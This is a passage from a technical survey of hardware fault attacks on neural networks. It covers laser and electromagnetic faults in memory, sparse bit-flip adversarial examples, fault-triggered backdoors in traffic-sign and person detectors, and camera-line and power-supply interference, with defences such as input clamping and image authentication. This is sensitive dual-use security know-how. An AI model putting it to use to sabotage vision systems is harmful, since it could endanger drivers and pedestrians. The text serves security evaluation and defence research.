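Dumont and colleagues report no measurements of how much a network's running time varies, so it is hard to tell how serious this obstacle is. In later experiments, Dumont, Hector and colleagues avoided it by adding a trigger signal to the network's code to time the laser. This is reasonable for an evaluator who has full access to the device and wants to measure the worst case, but an ordinary attacker would need another way to synchronise the laser.

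An attacker could monitor an electrical signal from the device and inject the fault when a familiar pattern appears. Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino, cited in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), used this kind of waveform matching to attack neural networks on a microcontroller. If the matching works well enough, variable running time doesn't protect the last layers.

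Faults in the input are still easier to time. An image stays in SRAM from when the device stores it until the first layer finishes reading it. If a fault changes the stored bit at any point before the first read, the whole computation uses the wrong value, so the attacker doesn't have to hit one exact clock cycle. A convolutional layer reads each pixel several times, so a fault between those reads affects only the later ones. The attacker also doesn't have to predict how long earlier layers will take, because the first layer reads the image directly.

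A fault that changes a value only as the processor reads it, leaving the stored copy intact, doesn't have this advantage because it needs precise timing wherever the data is stored.

### What the hidden layers tolerate

There is good evidence that networks tolerate random faults. Dumont and colleagues cite results from Ares, a tool for simulating hardware faults, showing that networks withstand many random errors and that activations, the intermediate values, are less sensitive than weights. They also cite simulations by Breier and colleagues on a small MNIST network, in which an attacker had to disturb up to 40% of the neurons in the last hidden layer to cause errors on half the images.

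*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) measured this tolerance for weights. Randomly flipping 0.1% of the weight bits in a CIFAR-10 network, about 44,000 flips, raised its error rate only from 4.32% to 5.54%. Flipping 1% raised it to about 32%.

But the argument compares random faults in the hidden layers with carefully chosen faults in the input. Dumont and colleagues say that random faults do little damage in either place. They also mention an attack that ruined a large network by flipping 13 bits in its weights, so chosen faults can do great damage outside the input too.

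An attacker could also choose faults in the activations. The activations of any hidden layer are the input to the layers after it, so the search methods for sparse attacks apply to them too. The search is especially simple in the last hidden layer because the class scores are weighted sums of its activations. The attacker can therefore rank the flips by their effect on the margin, as with the four greyscale pixels in the linear example.

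That hidden layers tolerate random faults is therefore a weak reason to target the input instead. A better reason is that a small change to the input spreads through the network, and Croce and Hein found that it affects about a fifth of the values in the last hidden layer. An attacker would need far more faults to produce the same changes directly in that layer, although a smaller set of changes there might also change the label.

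### Knowing the image

If a device takes its images straight from a sensor, the attacker has no file to edit and usually can't read the image either. The 19 flips that work on one picture of a horse may not work on the next, so the attacker must know what the network is about to receive or find flips that work on many images.

Sometimes the attacker can control the scene. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock knows whose face will be in front of the camera, can try many times and needs to succeed only once. However, the lock opens only for particular people, so this requires a harder, targeted attack. A camera fixed on a conveyor belt or an empty corridor also records much the same picture every time. Even then, sensor noise and small changes in lighting can alter the margin between frames, so a flip that barely works on one frame may fail on another.

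For less predictable scenes, the attacker needs what Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, call a universal perturbation, which is a single fixed change that alters the label of most images. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, looked for sparse ones. Their method tries to disturb an early hidden layer as much as possible, since the disturbance then passes through the rest of the network. If J(x) is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes to image x affect that layer, the problem is

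maximise Σₓ ‖J(x)ε‖_q^q over ε, subject to ‖ε‖∞ = 1 and ‖ε‖₀ ≤ k

where ε is the fixed change and the sum runs over 256 sample images. The number q, which the researchers tune, determines how they measure the disturbance.

The algorithm starts with a random pattern and calculates how it disturbs the layer for each sample image. It uses the derivatives in reverse to find which input values contribute most to that disturbance, keeps the strongest k, and sets each to the maximum change in the more damaging direction. It repeats these steps while gradually reducing k. On some networks, it selected small square patches instead of separate pixels.

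Kuvshinova and colleagues tested the patterns on ImageNet and compared them with a dense universal attack, which could change every value but by no more than 10 steps out of 255. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes. The table converts their percentages of pixels into numbers for each network's image size:

| Network | Fooling rate of the dense attack | Fooling rate with 5% of pixels | Pixels needed to match the dense attack |
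|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 50.1% | 94.6% | about 190 |
| ResNet152 | 35.9% | 94.8% | about 135 |
| DenseNet161 | 34.3% | 89.1% | about 250 |
| InceptionV3 | 27.9% | 85.0% | about 500 |

Other networks were more resistant. With 5% of the pixels, the fooling rate was 52.5% on ViT, a transformer, and only 15.2% on EfficientNetB3. A median filter helped on some networks but not on others. With a 3-by-3 window, it lowered the fooling rate from 37.1% to 17.3% on EfficientNetB0 but raised it from 89.1% to 95.3% on DenseNet161.

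These patterns are very large for a hardware attack, even though they are small for an image attack. To force a channel to 0 or 255 without knowing its current value, the attacker has to target all eight of its bits. Even if each pixel needs a change in only one channel, the attacker has to target 1,080 bits to change 135 pixels, and the pattern fools the network on only about a third of images.

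The same set of bit-flips also changes different images in different ways. Flipping the top bit brightens a dark pixel and darkens a bright one, so the same flip can help the attacker on one image and hurt on another. Forcing the bit to 1 or to 0 avoids this, but has no effect on images where the bit already has that value.

However, the attacker may not need the target network's weights. A pattern that Kuvshinova and colleagues computed on ViT fooled ResNet101 on 98.3% of images, but none of the patterns from other networks fooled EfficientNetB3 on more than 14.7%. These patterns covered 5% of the pixels, so the figures don't show whether a few bit flips would transfer as well.

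### Choosing the flips in time

An attacker who can read each frame as it arrives can choose flips for that image, but must do so before the network processes it. At ten frames per second, that leaves less than a tenth of a second. In Croce and Hein's tests, CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and SparseFool took one second.

A gradient is much faster. Let gᵢ be the change in the margin for each step by which input value i rises. Flipping bit b of that value is then predicted to change the margin by

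gᵢ × s × 2ᵇ

where s is +1 if the bit is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Suppose the margin is 0.4, the value is 90, or 01011010 in binary, and g is −0.004. Flipping the top bit adds 128 and is predicted to lower the margin by 0.512, to −0.112, so the label changes. Flipping the next bit subtracts 64 and is predicted to raise the margin by 0.256, which makes the attack harder.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every value, which the attacker can use to predict the effect of each of the 24,576 flips. The attacker can then test the most promising ones. The predictions are only rough, because flipping a top bit, like recolouring a whole pixel, is a large change.

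The attacker must then aim the fault at the chosen bit, and may have to do this again for every frame. Many systems don't act on a single frame. Suppose a system must misclassify ten frames in a row before it does what the attacker wants. If each fault succeeds independently 90% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. At 50% per frame, it is about one in a thousand.

An attacker who controls the scene can photograph it in advance, compute the flips and aim at the same bit every time, which avoids most of this. The one-bit attack is therefore most plausible for a fixed or staged scene.

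### Number formats

So far the pixels have been unsigned 8-bit integers, in which flipping one bit changes the value by at most 128. Some microcontroller software uses signed 8-bit integers instead, which run from −128 to 127. The top bit then counts as −128 rather than 128, so flipping it still changes the value by 128, but setting it to 1 lowers the value instead of raising it. In an example from Dumont and colleagues' slides, setting the top bit of a weight turns 32 into −96. An attacker who can only set bits therefore needs to know the device's format to predict whether setting the top bit will brighten or darken a pixel.

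Floating-point numbers allow much larger changes. A 32-bit float has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

Software that uses floats often scales pixels to between 0 and 1. A mid-grey value of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. These are the results of flipping different bits:

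| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping the top exponent bit raises the exponent field from 126 to 254, which multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸. The flip multiplies every other scaled pixel value by the same factor, except the two extremes. White, which is 1.0, becomes infinity. Black, which is zero and has no bits set, becomes 2.0, so the flip has comparatively little effect on the mostly black background of an MNIST digit.

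The top exponent bit starts at 0 for all these values, so an attacker who can only set bits can still make this change. An attacker who can only reset bits can make a pixel almost black by clearing the second exponent bit. In an 8-bit image, blacking out a value takes up to eight resets.

A value of 10³⁸ hardly counts as a sparse adversarial example in the usual sense. The theory of Shamir and colleagues allows pixels to take any value, but ordinary attacks search for changes within the normal range. A value this large requires no search. A 32-bit float keeps only about seven significant digits, so rounding removes the contributions of normal pixels when the network adds them to one this large. As the value spreads through the layers, it can overwhelm everything else in the image. It can also exceed the format's maximum, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and become infinite. Subtracting one infinity from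 another gives "not a number", and the final label then depends on how the software handles such values.

The attacker may therefore be able to use the same flip on almost any image, without knowing what it shows. The attacker also needs less precise aim, because one in 32 bits of the stored image is a top exponent bit, whereas only 19 of the horse image's 24,576 bits are known to work. But the attacker has little control over which wrong label results.

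This kind of fault is also easy to stop. If the device limits every input to between 0 and 1 just before the first layer uses it, a value of 10³⁸ becomes 1.0, and the fault only sets one channel of one pixel to its maximum. Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest similarly limiting the values in each layer, which would weaken patterns that depend on extreme inputs. Limiting the input doesn't help against flips in an 8-bit image, because every possible result is a valid pixel value.

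Small devices often use 8-bit networks to save memory and time. Dumont and colleagues note that attacks on full-precision floating-point models are much easier and don't reflect current practice on embedded hardware. Their horse, deer and truck examples are more relevant to such devices than the bit flip that changes a value to 10³⁸, but only if the ResNet's input pixels were 8-bit integers, which the paper doesn't state.

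## Laser faults in single bits of a microcontroller

The one-bit attack was a simulation, but the 2021 paper also includes a physical experiment. Dumont and colleagues aimed a laser at the flash memory of a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M3 processor, a common design in small connected devices. The chip ran a short test program instead of a neural network. The program loaded a 32-bit word from flash, and the researchers fired the laser during the read.

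The researchers tested a word of 32 zeros, to detect any bit that the laser forced to 1, and a word of 32 ones, to detect any bit that it forced to 0. With the zeros, moving the laser along one axis of the memory set each of the 32 bits in turn, one bit per position, while moving it along the other axis made no difference. With the ones, they could not force any bit to 0. The faults were predictable and repeatable, except at a few points where leftover packaging plastic blocked the beam.

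The researchers then added a second laser spot. They kept the first on the lowest bit and moved the second across the memory, setting each of the other 31 bits in turn at the same time as the lowest.

### Why the laser only sets bits

Flash stores a bit as electric charge trapped in a transistor. According to the group's 2022 slides, the chip reads the bit by comparing the cell's current with a reference level. A cell without trapped charge lets through a current above the reference, which the chip reads as a 1. Trapped charge keeps the current below the reference, and the chip reads a 0. Laser light creates an extra current in nearby transistors that are switched off but share the same wire, called a bit line. This extra current can push the current of a 0 above the reference, so that the chip reads a 1, but it doesn't affect a 1 because that current is already above the reference.

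The laser does not change the trapped charge, so the next read without a laser returns the correct value. One bit line serves the same bit position in many words, so moving the laser along the second axis had no effect. The laser's position therefore determines which bit of a word changes, and its timing determines which word. In another test, Dumont and colleagues set one bit of a floating-point number as the processor loaded it, which changed 2.0 to 512.

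### The smallest change when bits can only be set

The 19 successful changes to the horse image were bit-flips, a stronger kind of fault than the laser produced in flash. If an attacker can only set bits, the minimal-change problem becomes

minimise the number of bits that differ between x and x′, subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x) and x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every bit i

The last condition requires every bit that is already 1 to stay 1. It only removes solutions, so the minimal bit distance can only stay the same or grow. Sometimes no solution is left, as in the earlier example with four greyscale pixels.

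In less extreme cases the attack merely becomes more expensive. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and three pixels affect it:

| Pixel | Value | In binary | Useful direction | Drop in margin per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 11001000 | darker | 0.004 |
| B | 144 | 10010000 | brighter | 0.003 |
| C | 60 | 00111100 | brighter | 0.001 |

An attacker who can flip any bit needs one fault, because clearing the top bit of A darkens it by 128 steps and lowers the margin by 0.512. An attacker who can only set bits cannot darken A. The best remaining choices are the bit worth 64 in B (which lowers the margin by 0.192), the top bit of C (0.128) and the bit worth 32 in B (0.096). Together they lower the margin by 0.416, so the attack takes three faults.

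Even changing three bits may not be possible. If the pixels are in the same 32-bit word, these bits are on three different bit lines, and a laser with two spots can hit only two of them during one read. The best pair lowers the margin by 0.32, which is not enough.

How much this matters depends on the image. If half of a CIFAR-10 image's 24,576 bits are 1, the attacker loses half of the possible flips. The attacker loses a much smaller share with an MNIST digit, because nearly all the bits in its black background are 0.

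### Laser faults in SRAM

The image would be in SRAM, not flash. Dumont and colleagues did not fire the laser at their own chip's SRAM, so the evidence on SRAM faults comes from earlier experiments on other chips.

An SRAM cell contains two inverters, circuits that each output the opposite of their input. Each one's output is the other's input, so the pair holds its state. If laser light creates enough current in a transistor that is off, one inverter's output changes, which changes the other's, and the cell settles in the opposite state. Unlike the fault in flash, this one changes the stored value, which stays wrong until the chip writes to the cell again.

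Roscian and colleagues mapped this effect in the memory of an 8-bit microcontroller. Each cell had one zone where the laser set the bit and another where it reset the bit, and the two never overlapped. They succeeded in nearly 99% of their attempts to change a single bit without changing any other bit in the memory. Lacruche, Borrel and colleagues (2015), in *Laser Fault Injection into SRAM cells*, repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses. They found four sensitive zones per cell instead of two, but still no bit-flips. At the few positions where the laser seemed able to cause both kinds of fault, it was setting a bit in one cell and resetting a bit in the next.

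SRAM suits an attack on the image better than flash does. An attacker who knows a bit's value can target the zone that will change it, so every flip is possible and the minimal bit distance doesn't grow. The faults also persist, so the attacker can make several one after another, as long as the last comes before the first layer reads the image. An attacker who doesn't know the image must guess which zone to hit.

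The main doubt is whether lasers can be as precise on newer chips. The cells that Roscian and colleagues mapped were about 5 micrometres wide, in a chip made with a 350-nanometre process. A laser spot cannot be much smaller than one micrometre, and its effect can extend beyond the spot. If cells shrink in proportion to the process, a cell in a 40-nanometre chip would be about 0.6 micrometres wide, smaller than the spot. When Roscian and colleagues used a spot as wide as a cell, their map no longer showed separate cells. None of these SRAM experiments involved an image or a neural network.

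### Activation functions

*DeepLaser* (2018) described the first physical fault attack on a neural network. Breier and colleagues ran small networks on an 8-bit microcontroller and used a laser to make the processor skip single instructions while it computed an activation function, the nonlinear last step in each neuron's calculation.

The effect of a fault depended on the activation function. The code for ReLU keeps a positive value and then jumps over the line that would replace it with zero. A fault that skips the jump makes the neuron output zero whatever its input. The sigmoid function is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and skipping the negation of x turns an output y into 1 − y, so 0.9 becomes 0.1. The same fault in the hyperbolic tangent turns y into −y. Faults in softmax produced either no output or invalid values.

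Breier and colleagues then simulated these faults in larger networks that classify MNIST digits, hitting randomly chosen neurons rather than the most influential ones. To cause errors on more than half of the images, an attacker had to hit at least half of the neurons in the last hidden layer if those neurons used sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. Dumont and colleagues cite a lower figure, 40%, from a follow-up published in 2020.

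### Setting bits in the weights

In 2023, Dumont and colleagues combined the precise flash fault with a search for the most damaging bits. They attacked networks running on a microcontroller. Each 32-bit word held four 8-bit weights, so a laser in a fixed position could affect one bit in a quarter of the weights, or in half of them with two spots.

Their first target was a network that sorts iris flowers into three species, with 40 weights in the attacked layer. They fired the laser every time the chip loaded one of these weights. At the most damaging position, this changed only five bits, because the other targeted bits were already 1. Accuracy still fell to 30%, about the same as guessing.

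For a larger network, which classified 92% of MNIST digits correctly, they adapted a known search method called the bit-flip attack to the limits of the laser:

1. Use the gradient to rank the bits of the weights by how much changing them would increase the network's loss.
2. Discard bits that are already 1 and bits that are not on the chosen bit line.
3. Set the best remaining bit, then repeat until the budget of 20 faults runs out.

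They simulated this for every bit line and chose the one that did the most damage, which held the top bit of the second weight in each word. They then aimed the laser there and fired only when the chip read one of the 20 chosen weights. Faults in five of the network's 4,960 bits lowered accuracy to 39%. Ten faults lowered it to 25%, and another ten did not lower it further.

The real attack was slightly more damaging than the simulated one, perhaps because the laser also affected neighbouring cells. Otherwise the results agreed closely, so a simulation that follows the fault model can predict what a laser will do to a small network. Simulation might also work for the input attack, but only if someone establishes an equally reliable fault model for the memory that holds the image.

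An attacker who sets bits in the weights must know the weights to choose the bits, but does not need to know the image. The faults last for only one read, so the attacker must repeat them for every image. They also lower accuracy in general, whereas an attacker who changes the input can try to change the label of one particular image.

The same kind of fault can reveal the weights. If setting a bit to 1 changes the network's output, the bit was 0, and if the output stays the same for many inputs, the bit was probably already 1. In a simulation with 500 random images, Dumont and colleagues recovered 91.9% of the top bits in a network with about 109,000 parameters.

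Some experimental chips store weights as the electrical resistance of components called memristors, rather than as bits. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, simulated a laser attack on such a chip that changed targeted weights by about 143%. Bit distance doesn't apply to these chips, because a fault can change a weight by any amount.

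### Electromagnetic pulses

An electromagnetic pulse is much less selective than a laser. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, stored the weights of four image networks in a separate SRAM chip, 4 megabytes at a time, and hit the chip with a single pulse. They then read the weights back and ran the networks on an ordinary graphics processor. One pulse changed an average of 6% to 7.5% of the bits, depending on the number format, or at least two million bits in 4 megabytes.

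The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the number format. Almost every network with 32-bit floating-point weights did no better than guessing after one pulse. About 1.3% of the attacked weights had turned into "not a number" values, which then spread through the network. Networks with 8-bit integer weights did better, because no fault can push such a weight outside its normal range.

VGG-11 with 8-bit weights still classified 68.1% of images correctly after a pulse hit the middle of its weights, almost the same as with no attack. This is partly because VGG-11 has one very large layer, and the pulse changed only about 0.6% of the weights in it. But the accuracy of the 32-bit version dropped to 0.05% when the pulse hit the middle, so the number format also mattered. A pulse in the first layers reduced the accuracy of every version of VGG-11 to 0.15% or less.

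Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, attacked a complete device, a USB accelerator for neural networks. They searched for sensitive places on the chip and then fired 256 single pulses at one of them for each network, both while it was classifying images and just before it started. The table gives the share of pulses that led to each outcome:

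| Network and timing | Accuracy about the same | Smaller change | Lasting collapse | Device stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during | 57% | under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, during | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11, during | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11, before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

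In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model, but the device kept returning answers as usual. When the device stopped working instead, it had to be switched off and on again, which its user would probably notice.

Since pulses also worked before classification began, they must have corrupted something already stored on the device. Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether this was the weights, the program or the settings, and they could not control the result. They recorded the full output for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12, the network gave every image the same label, but that label varied from one collapse to the next even though the pulses were identical.

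The collapse rates of 18% to 31% apply only to a place the researchers had chosen for its sensitivity. When they fired the laser at 2,750 random positions before classification, only three pulses caused a clear collapse.

### Access, cost and repeatability

All these attacks require physical access, but laser attacks are more invasive. To reach the Cortex-M3's memory, Dumont and colleagues had to open the back of the chip. The electromagnetic attack on the USB accelerator only required removing the plastic casing, not opening the chip's package. Its pulse generator was a low-cost commercial tool, whereas precise lasers are expensive. Cheaper lasers are an active area of research, according to Liu and colleagues, but platforms with two laser spots are still uncommon.

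A laser attacker also needs a map of the chip. In *DeepLaser*, the area where the laser had any effect was less than a thousandth of the chip's surface. For the attack on weights, Dumont and colleagues consider the microcontroller's complexity a bigger obstacle than the network's size, because they must work out how the flash is organised before they can aim at a particular bit. They leave newer processors, such as the Cortex-M4 and M7, to future work. An evaluator can map the chip by writing known values to memory and checking which ones change. CEA's *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* presents the laser work as a step towards certifying embedded AI, where the evaluator has this access.

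Both methods gave repeatable results. The laser set the same bit each time it returned to the same position. The pulses on the separate SRAM chip also corrupted the same addresses day after day, but they corrupted millions of bits at once. On the USB accelerator, only the failure rate was repeatable. On each of two days, 10 of 64 pulses caused a lasting collapse. Kučerák and colleagues had only one such device, so the sensitive places may be different on another.

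## Faults on the line between camera and processor

None of the laser or electromagnetic experiments above changed an image, but researchers at Ritsumeikan University in Japan did so by attacking the wires between the camera's image sensor and the processor that runs the network. The wires usually follow MIPI CSI-2, a standard maintained by an industry group, the MIPI Alliance. An attacker who interferes with these wires doesn't need an image file, which is the situation Dumont and colleagues had in mind.

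### From a disturbed signal to wrong pixels

The sensor sends a picture row by row as a stream of bits. Each bit is a small voltage difference between two wires, and the receiver reads a positive difference as 1 and a negative one as 0. Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, connected a device that adds a second signal to the line, ideally twice as strong as the sensor's. If the sensor's two signals are written as +1 and −1, adding +2 gives +3 or +1, so the receiver reads a 1 whatever the sensor sent. Adding −2 gives −1 or −3, so the receiver reads a 0. The fault can therefore force a bit to 1 or 0, but it cannot invert whatever bit the sensor sent. An added signal half as strong as the sensor's would change nothing, because the total would keep the sensor's sign.

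Timing determines where the wrong pixels appear. The time since the start of the frame gives the row, and the time since the start of the row gives the column. To put a square mark in the upper left corner, the device switches on briefly at the beginning of each of the first rows. For the rest of the frame, its two transmitters send opposite signals, which cancel out, and the picture arrives unchanged. The mark stays in the same corner wherever the camera points.

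The attacker has much less control over the values of those pixels, because the added signal only alternates between 1 and 0. If it switched exactly once per bit, every 8-bit value it covered would arrive as 10101010 or 01010101 (170 or 85). In practice the signal is not synchronised with the data, so the pattern drifts from row to row, and some of the sensor's bits get through whenever the added signal is weak.

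The mark also has to survive later processing. Each raw pixel records only one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. In the 2023 experiments, the software then shrank the picture from 1,200 by 1,200 pixels to 120 by 120, so about 100 raw pixels contributed to each network input pixel. If the shrinking averages them, a top-bit flip in one 8-bit raw pixel changes the result by only 1.28 steps out of 255. The researchers therefore disturbed a square of 80 by 80 raw pixels, or 0.44% of the picture, which shrank to 8 by 8.

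The mark changes about 25,600 bits, assuming that each raw pixel has eight bits and that half of the bits already have the value the fault imposes. This is roughly a thousand times as many bits as in a typical two-pixel change found by CornerSearch.

### A mark that triggers a backdoor

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. It can be planted by adding images with the trigger and a false label to the training data. Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Study of Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, tried this with MNIST digits and a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer that received the images from a camera. The mark produced by a fault on the line between them triggered the backdoor in 91% of cases, compared with 18% for conventional tampering with the input image. The usual method is to photograph the mark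 together with the scene, but the mark's position then varies from picture to picture, and even a small shift makes the attack much less reliable.

The 2023 experiments used traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers put simulated marks on 2,000 of the 39,209 training images and labelled them all as a speed limit of 120 km/h. They then pointed the camera at 10 test images of each sign. The network classified 83% of these correctly without a fault, and with a fault it classified 91% of those from the other 42 classes as the 120 km/h limit. The paper's abstract has these two figures swapped. When the researchers printed the mark on the pictures and photographed them, only 11% of the attacks worked. This comparison favours the fault because the mark was always in the same corner of the training images. A backdoor trained on marks in different positions might respond better to a photographed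 one.

The mark has little effect on a network without the backdoor. In simulation, an ordinary network correctly classified 96% of clean images and 87% of marked ones, and the researchers attribute part of that drop to slight colour changes introduced when they generated the marked images. Sixty-four wrong pixels in a corner therefore do not turn most pictures into adversarial examples, even though two well-chosen pixels can fool many CIFAR-10 classifiers.

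A mark of this kind can also affect a whole scene. In *Misclassification and Disappearance against Object Detector Using Backdoor Attack*, Takubo, Oyama and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in a network that locates objects in a picture. The mark made one version of the network label every person as a car and another version miss every person.

These attacks require both a planted backdoor and a device wired to the camera line. Oyama and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the device in a shared car and trigger it later from a distance.

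### Adversarial examples for one traffic sign

*Adversarial Examples Created by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface* (Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's next attack, which needed no backdoor and disturbed several places in the picture instead of one corner. The group calculated in advance which places to disturb when a car drove past a particular traffic sign. In simulation, the network gave the label they wanted when they altered 5.2% to 5.5% of the image. The attack also worked on a real camera connected to a Raspberry Pi.

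Calculating the positions in advance solves one of the problems with the one-bit attack, which is that the attacker usually can't read the image in time to choose the bits. A traffic sign always looks roughly the same and stays in the same place. However, its position and size in the picture depend on where the car is. Oyama and colleagues therefore also looked for a single fault pattern that works on many versions of the picture. Let F be the pattern, |F| the number of pixels it covers, T₁ to Tₙ the different shifts and sizes, and t the label that the attacker wants. The ideal pattern solves

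minimise |F| over F, subject to M(F(Tᵢ(x))) = t for every i from 1 to n

Each extra version of the picture adds a condition, so the smallest working pattern either stays the same size or grows. Such a pattern is a limited kind of universal perturbation, since it has to work for one sign rather than most images. The researchers also developed a way to shrink these patterns, and report a high success rate when the sign's position and size change slightly.

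### Why 5% and not two pixels

On a picture of 120 by 120 pixels, the size used in the 2023 experiments, 5.2% to 5.5% would be about 750 to 790 pixels. The table compares this with some of the search methods described earlier:

| Attack | Images | Label the attacker wants | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | ImageNet | any wrong one | 0.05% |
| CornerSearch | CIFAR-10 | any wrong one | 0.2% |
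| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | CIFAR-10 | a random one | 1.3% |
| JSMA | CIFAR-10 | a random one | 5.7% |
| Oyama and colleagues (2024) | one traffic sign | a particular one | 5.2% to 5.5% |

The goal explains part of the difference, since a particular wrong label is harder to reach than any wrong label. The gap between JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 shows that the search method also matters, so a better search might find a smaller pattern.

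The fault is also less flexible than a digital attack. CornerSearch gives each pixel whichever extreme colour does the most damage, whereas the alternating signal imposes values that the attacker can't choose freely. If most of those values are near the middle of the range, changing each pixel has less effect and the attacker needs to change more pixels.

The change must also work on a photograph that hasn't been taken yet. The backdoored network in the 2023 experiments classified 94% of clean images correctly in simulation but only 83% when they came through the camera, a drop the researchers attributed to differences in position and brightness. Such differences can easily undo a pattern that only just changes the label in simulation, so the attacker has to lower the margin further than in a digital attack.

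Shrinking the picture greatly increases the number of raw pixels that the attacker has to disturb, and so the number of faults. It does not explain the percentage, because the total number of raw pixels grows by the same factor. If the 2024 attack used raw pictures of the same size as in 2023, it disturbed about 75,000 raw pixels.

The experiments don't separate these causes, so it is unclear how small the change could be. The attack changes about 5% of the picture, more than twice the share that researchers usually allow when they test defended models on CIFAR-10 (20 of 1,024 pixels). It is better described as structured than as sparse, because the fault produces small disturbed areas rather than isolated pixels with chosen colours. A median filter might therefore not remove these areas completely.

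### Losing rows to radio interference

Tapping the line is the least practical part of these attacks. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) notes that cameras are normally built so that outsiders cannot reach the line. Its attack instead disturbs the line with radio interference, and it worked on eight commercial camera systems in their original packaging from up to 30 centimetres away.

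Their attack makes use of the receiver's own error check. On the Raspberry Pi that they studied, the receiver discards a row if it detects a transmission error and writes the next good row in its place. This shifts everything below up by one row. The sensor's colour filters alternate, with blue and green in one row and green and red in the next, so the software now reads green values as red or blue and the reverse. The lower part of the picture turns purple and green until the receiver loses another row, which restores the order. The result is a coloured band across the picture. (Oyama and colleagues' disturbed rows did reach the processor of a Raspberry Pi 4, so not every error leads a receiver to discard the row.)

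Suppose a picture has 480 rows and the receiver loses rows 101 and 201. The 99 rows between them have the wrong colours, which is about a fifth of the picture. The rows below them have the right colours but sit two rows too high, and the last two rows are left over from an earlier frame. In total, 380 rows contain the wrong data, so the ℓ0 distance can be as much as 79% of the pixels. In a smooth part of the picture, though, moving the rows up by two changes the pixel values only slightly.

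A few corrupted bits in each of two rows can cause this. Unlike in the one-bit attack, the receiver turns a small fault into a large change before the network receives any input. The change is structured and dense by ℓ0 distance. The attacker can choose the band's position and width by timing the interference, but cannot choose the colours of individual pixels.

Jiang and colleagues showed three of the cameras 100 street scenes on a monitor and passed the cameras' output to four object detectors. The attack succeeded on 82.7% to 98.5% of attempts, depending on the detector. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one object disappeared, appeared or changed its label, which is an easy criterion to meet in a busy street scene. Objects disappeared in 77.2% of attempts, false ones appeared in 60.0%, and labels changed in 27.8%. The highest success rate against two face detectors was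 80.4%.

The researchers mainly studied untargeted attacks. They say an attacker who wanted to cause a particular mistake would need to obtain the camera's images in real time and control the interference precisely, which they considered too demanding without access to the camera's output. But they made some preliminary attempts to hide, create or alter specific objects.

### Stripes from the power supply

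*CamPI* (2026) describes an attack that adds a signal to the camera's power supply and worked on all six commercial cameras tried. According to Papernotes' *CamPI*, a summary of the paper, the interference enters while the sensor is reading out its pixels, before their values become digital. The sensor measures the pixels one after another at a fixed rate, fₛ per second. If the interference has a frequency f, much higher than this rate can capture, it appears in the picture as a slower wave with frequency

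f_alias = |f − k·fₛ|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Film-makers know the effect from wheels that seem to turn slowly backwards. For example, if the interference completes 1.01 cycles between one pixel and the next, the picture shows only the extra 0.01, which makes a stripe pattern that repeats every 100 pixels. If the time between the starts of two rows is 1,000 pixels long, each row starts at the same point in the pattern and the stripes are vertical. If it is 1,025 pixels long, each row starts a quarter of a cycle later and the stripes slant.

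The basic version is dense, changing nearly every pixel, but the attacker chooses only the frequency, strength and phase of one wave, which determine the whole pattern. The researchers simulated the process and used Carlini and Wagner's approach to find the values that best fooled a network. In simulation, the attack changed the label of 96.8% of images on average across seven ImageNet classifiers, and 90.6% on the most resistant one.

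An attacker can also disturb chosen parts of the picture by varying the strength of the wave as the sensor reads each row, which requires precise synchronisation with the camera. Papernotes describes a black-box attack that disturbs up to 256 blocks and finds them by differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack. Limiting the number of blocks makes the change sparser, although a block can contain many pixels. On 100 images with a real camera, this attack succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 92% for a white-box version limited by ℓ2 distance.

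*CamPI* calls the adversarial examples invisible because, unlike stickers or projected light, they add nothing to the object or the scene. Someone looking at the recorded picture could still notice the stripes. The attacker needs access to the power line but not to the data line.

An attacker can make a change this dense with a single signal in the power supply, but could not do it by flipping separate bits with a laser. The number of changed pixels therefore measures the attacker's effort well only when each change needs its own fault.

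### Authenticating the image

Oyama and colleagues recommend that the sensor attach a message authentication code to each image. This is a short number that the sensor computes from the image and a secret key. The processor has the same key, computes the number again and rejects the image if the two don't match. An attacker without the key can only guess, so with a 64-bit code, an altered image has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of passing.

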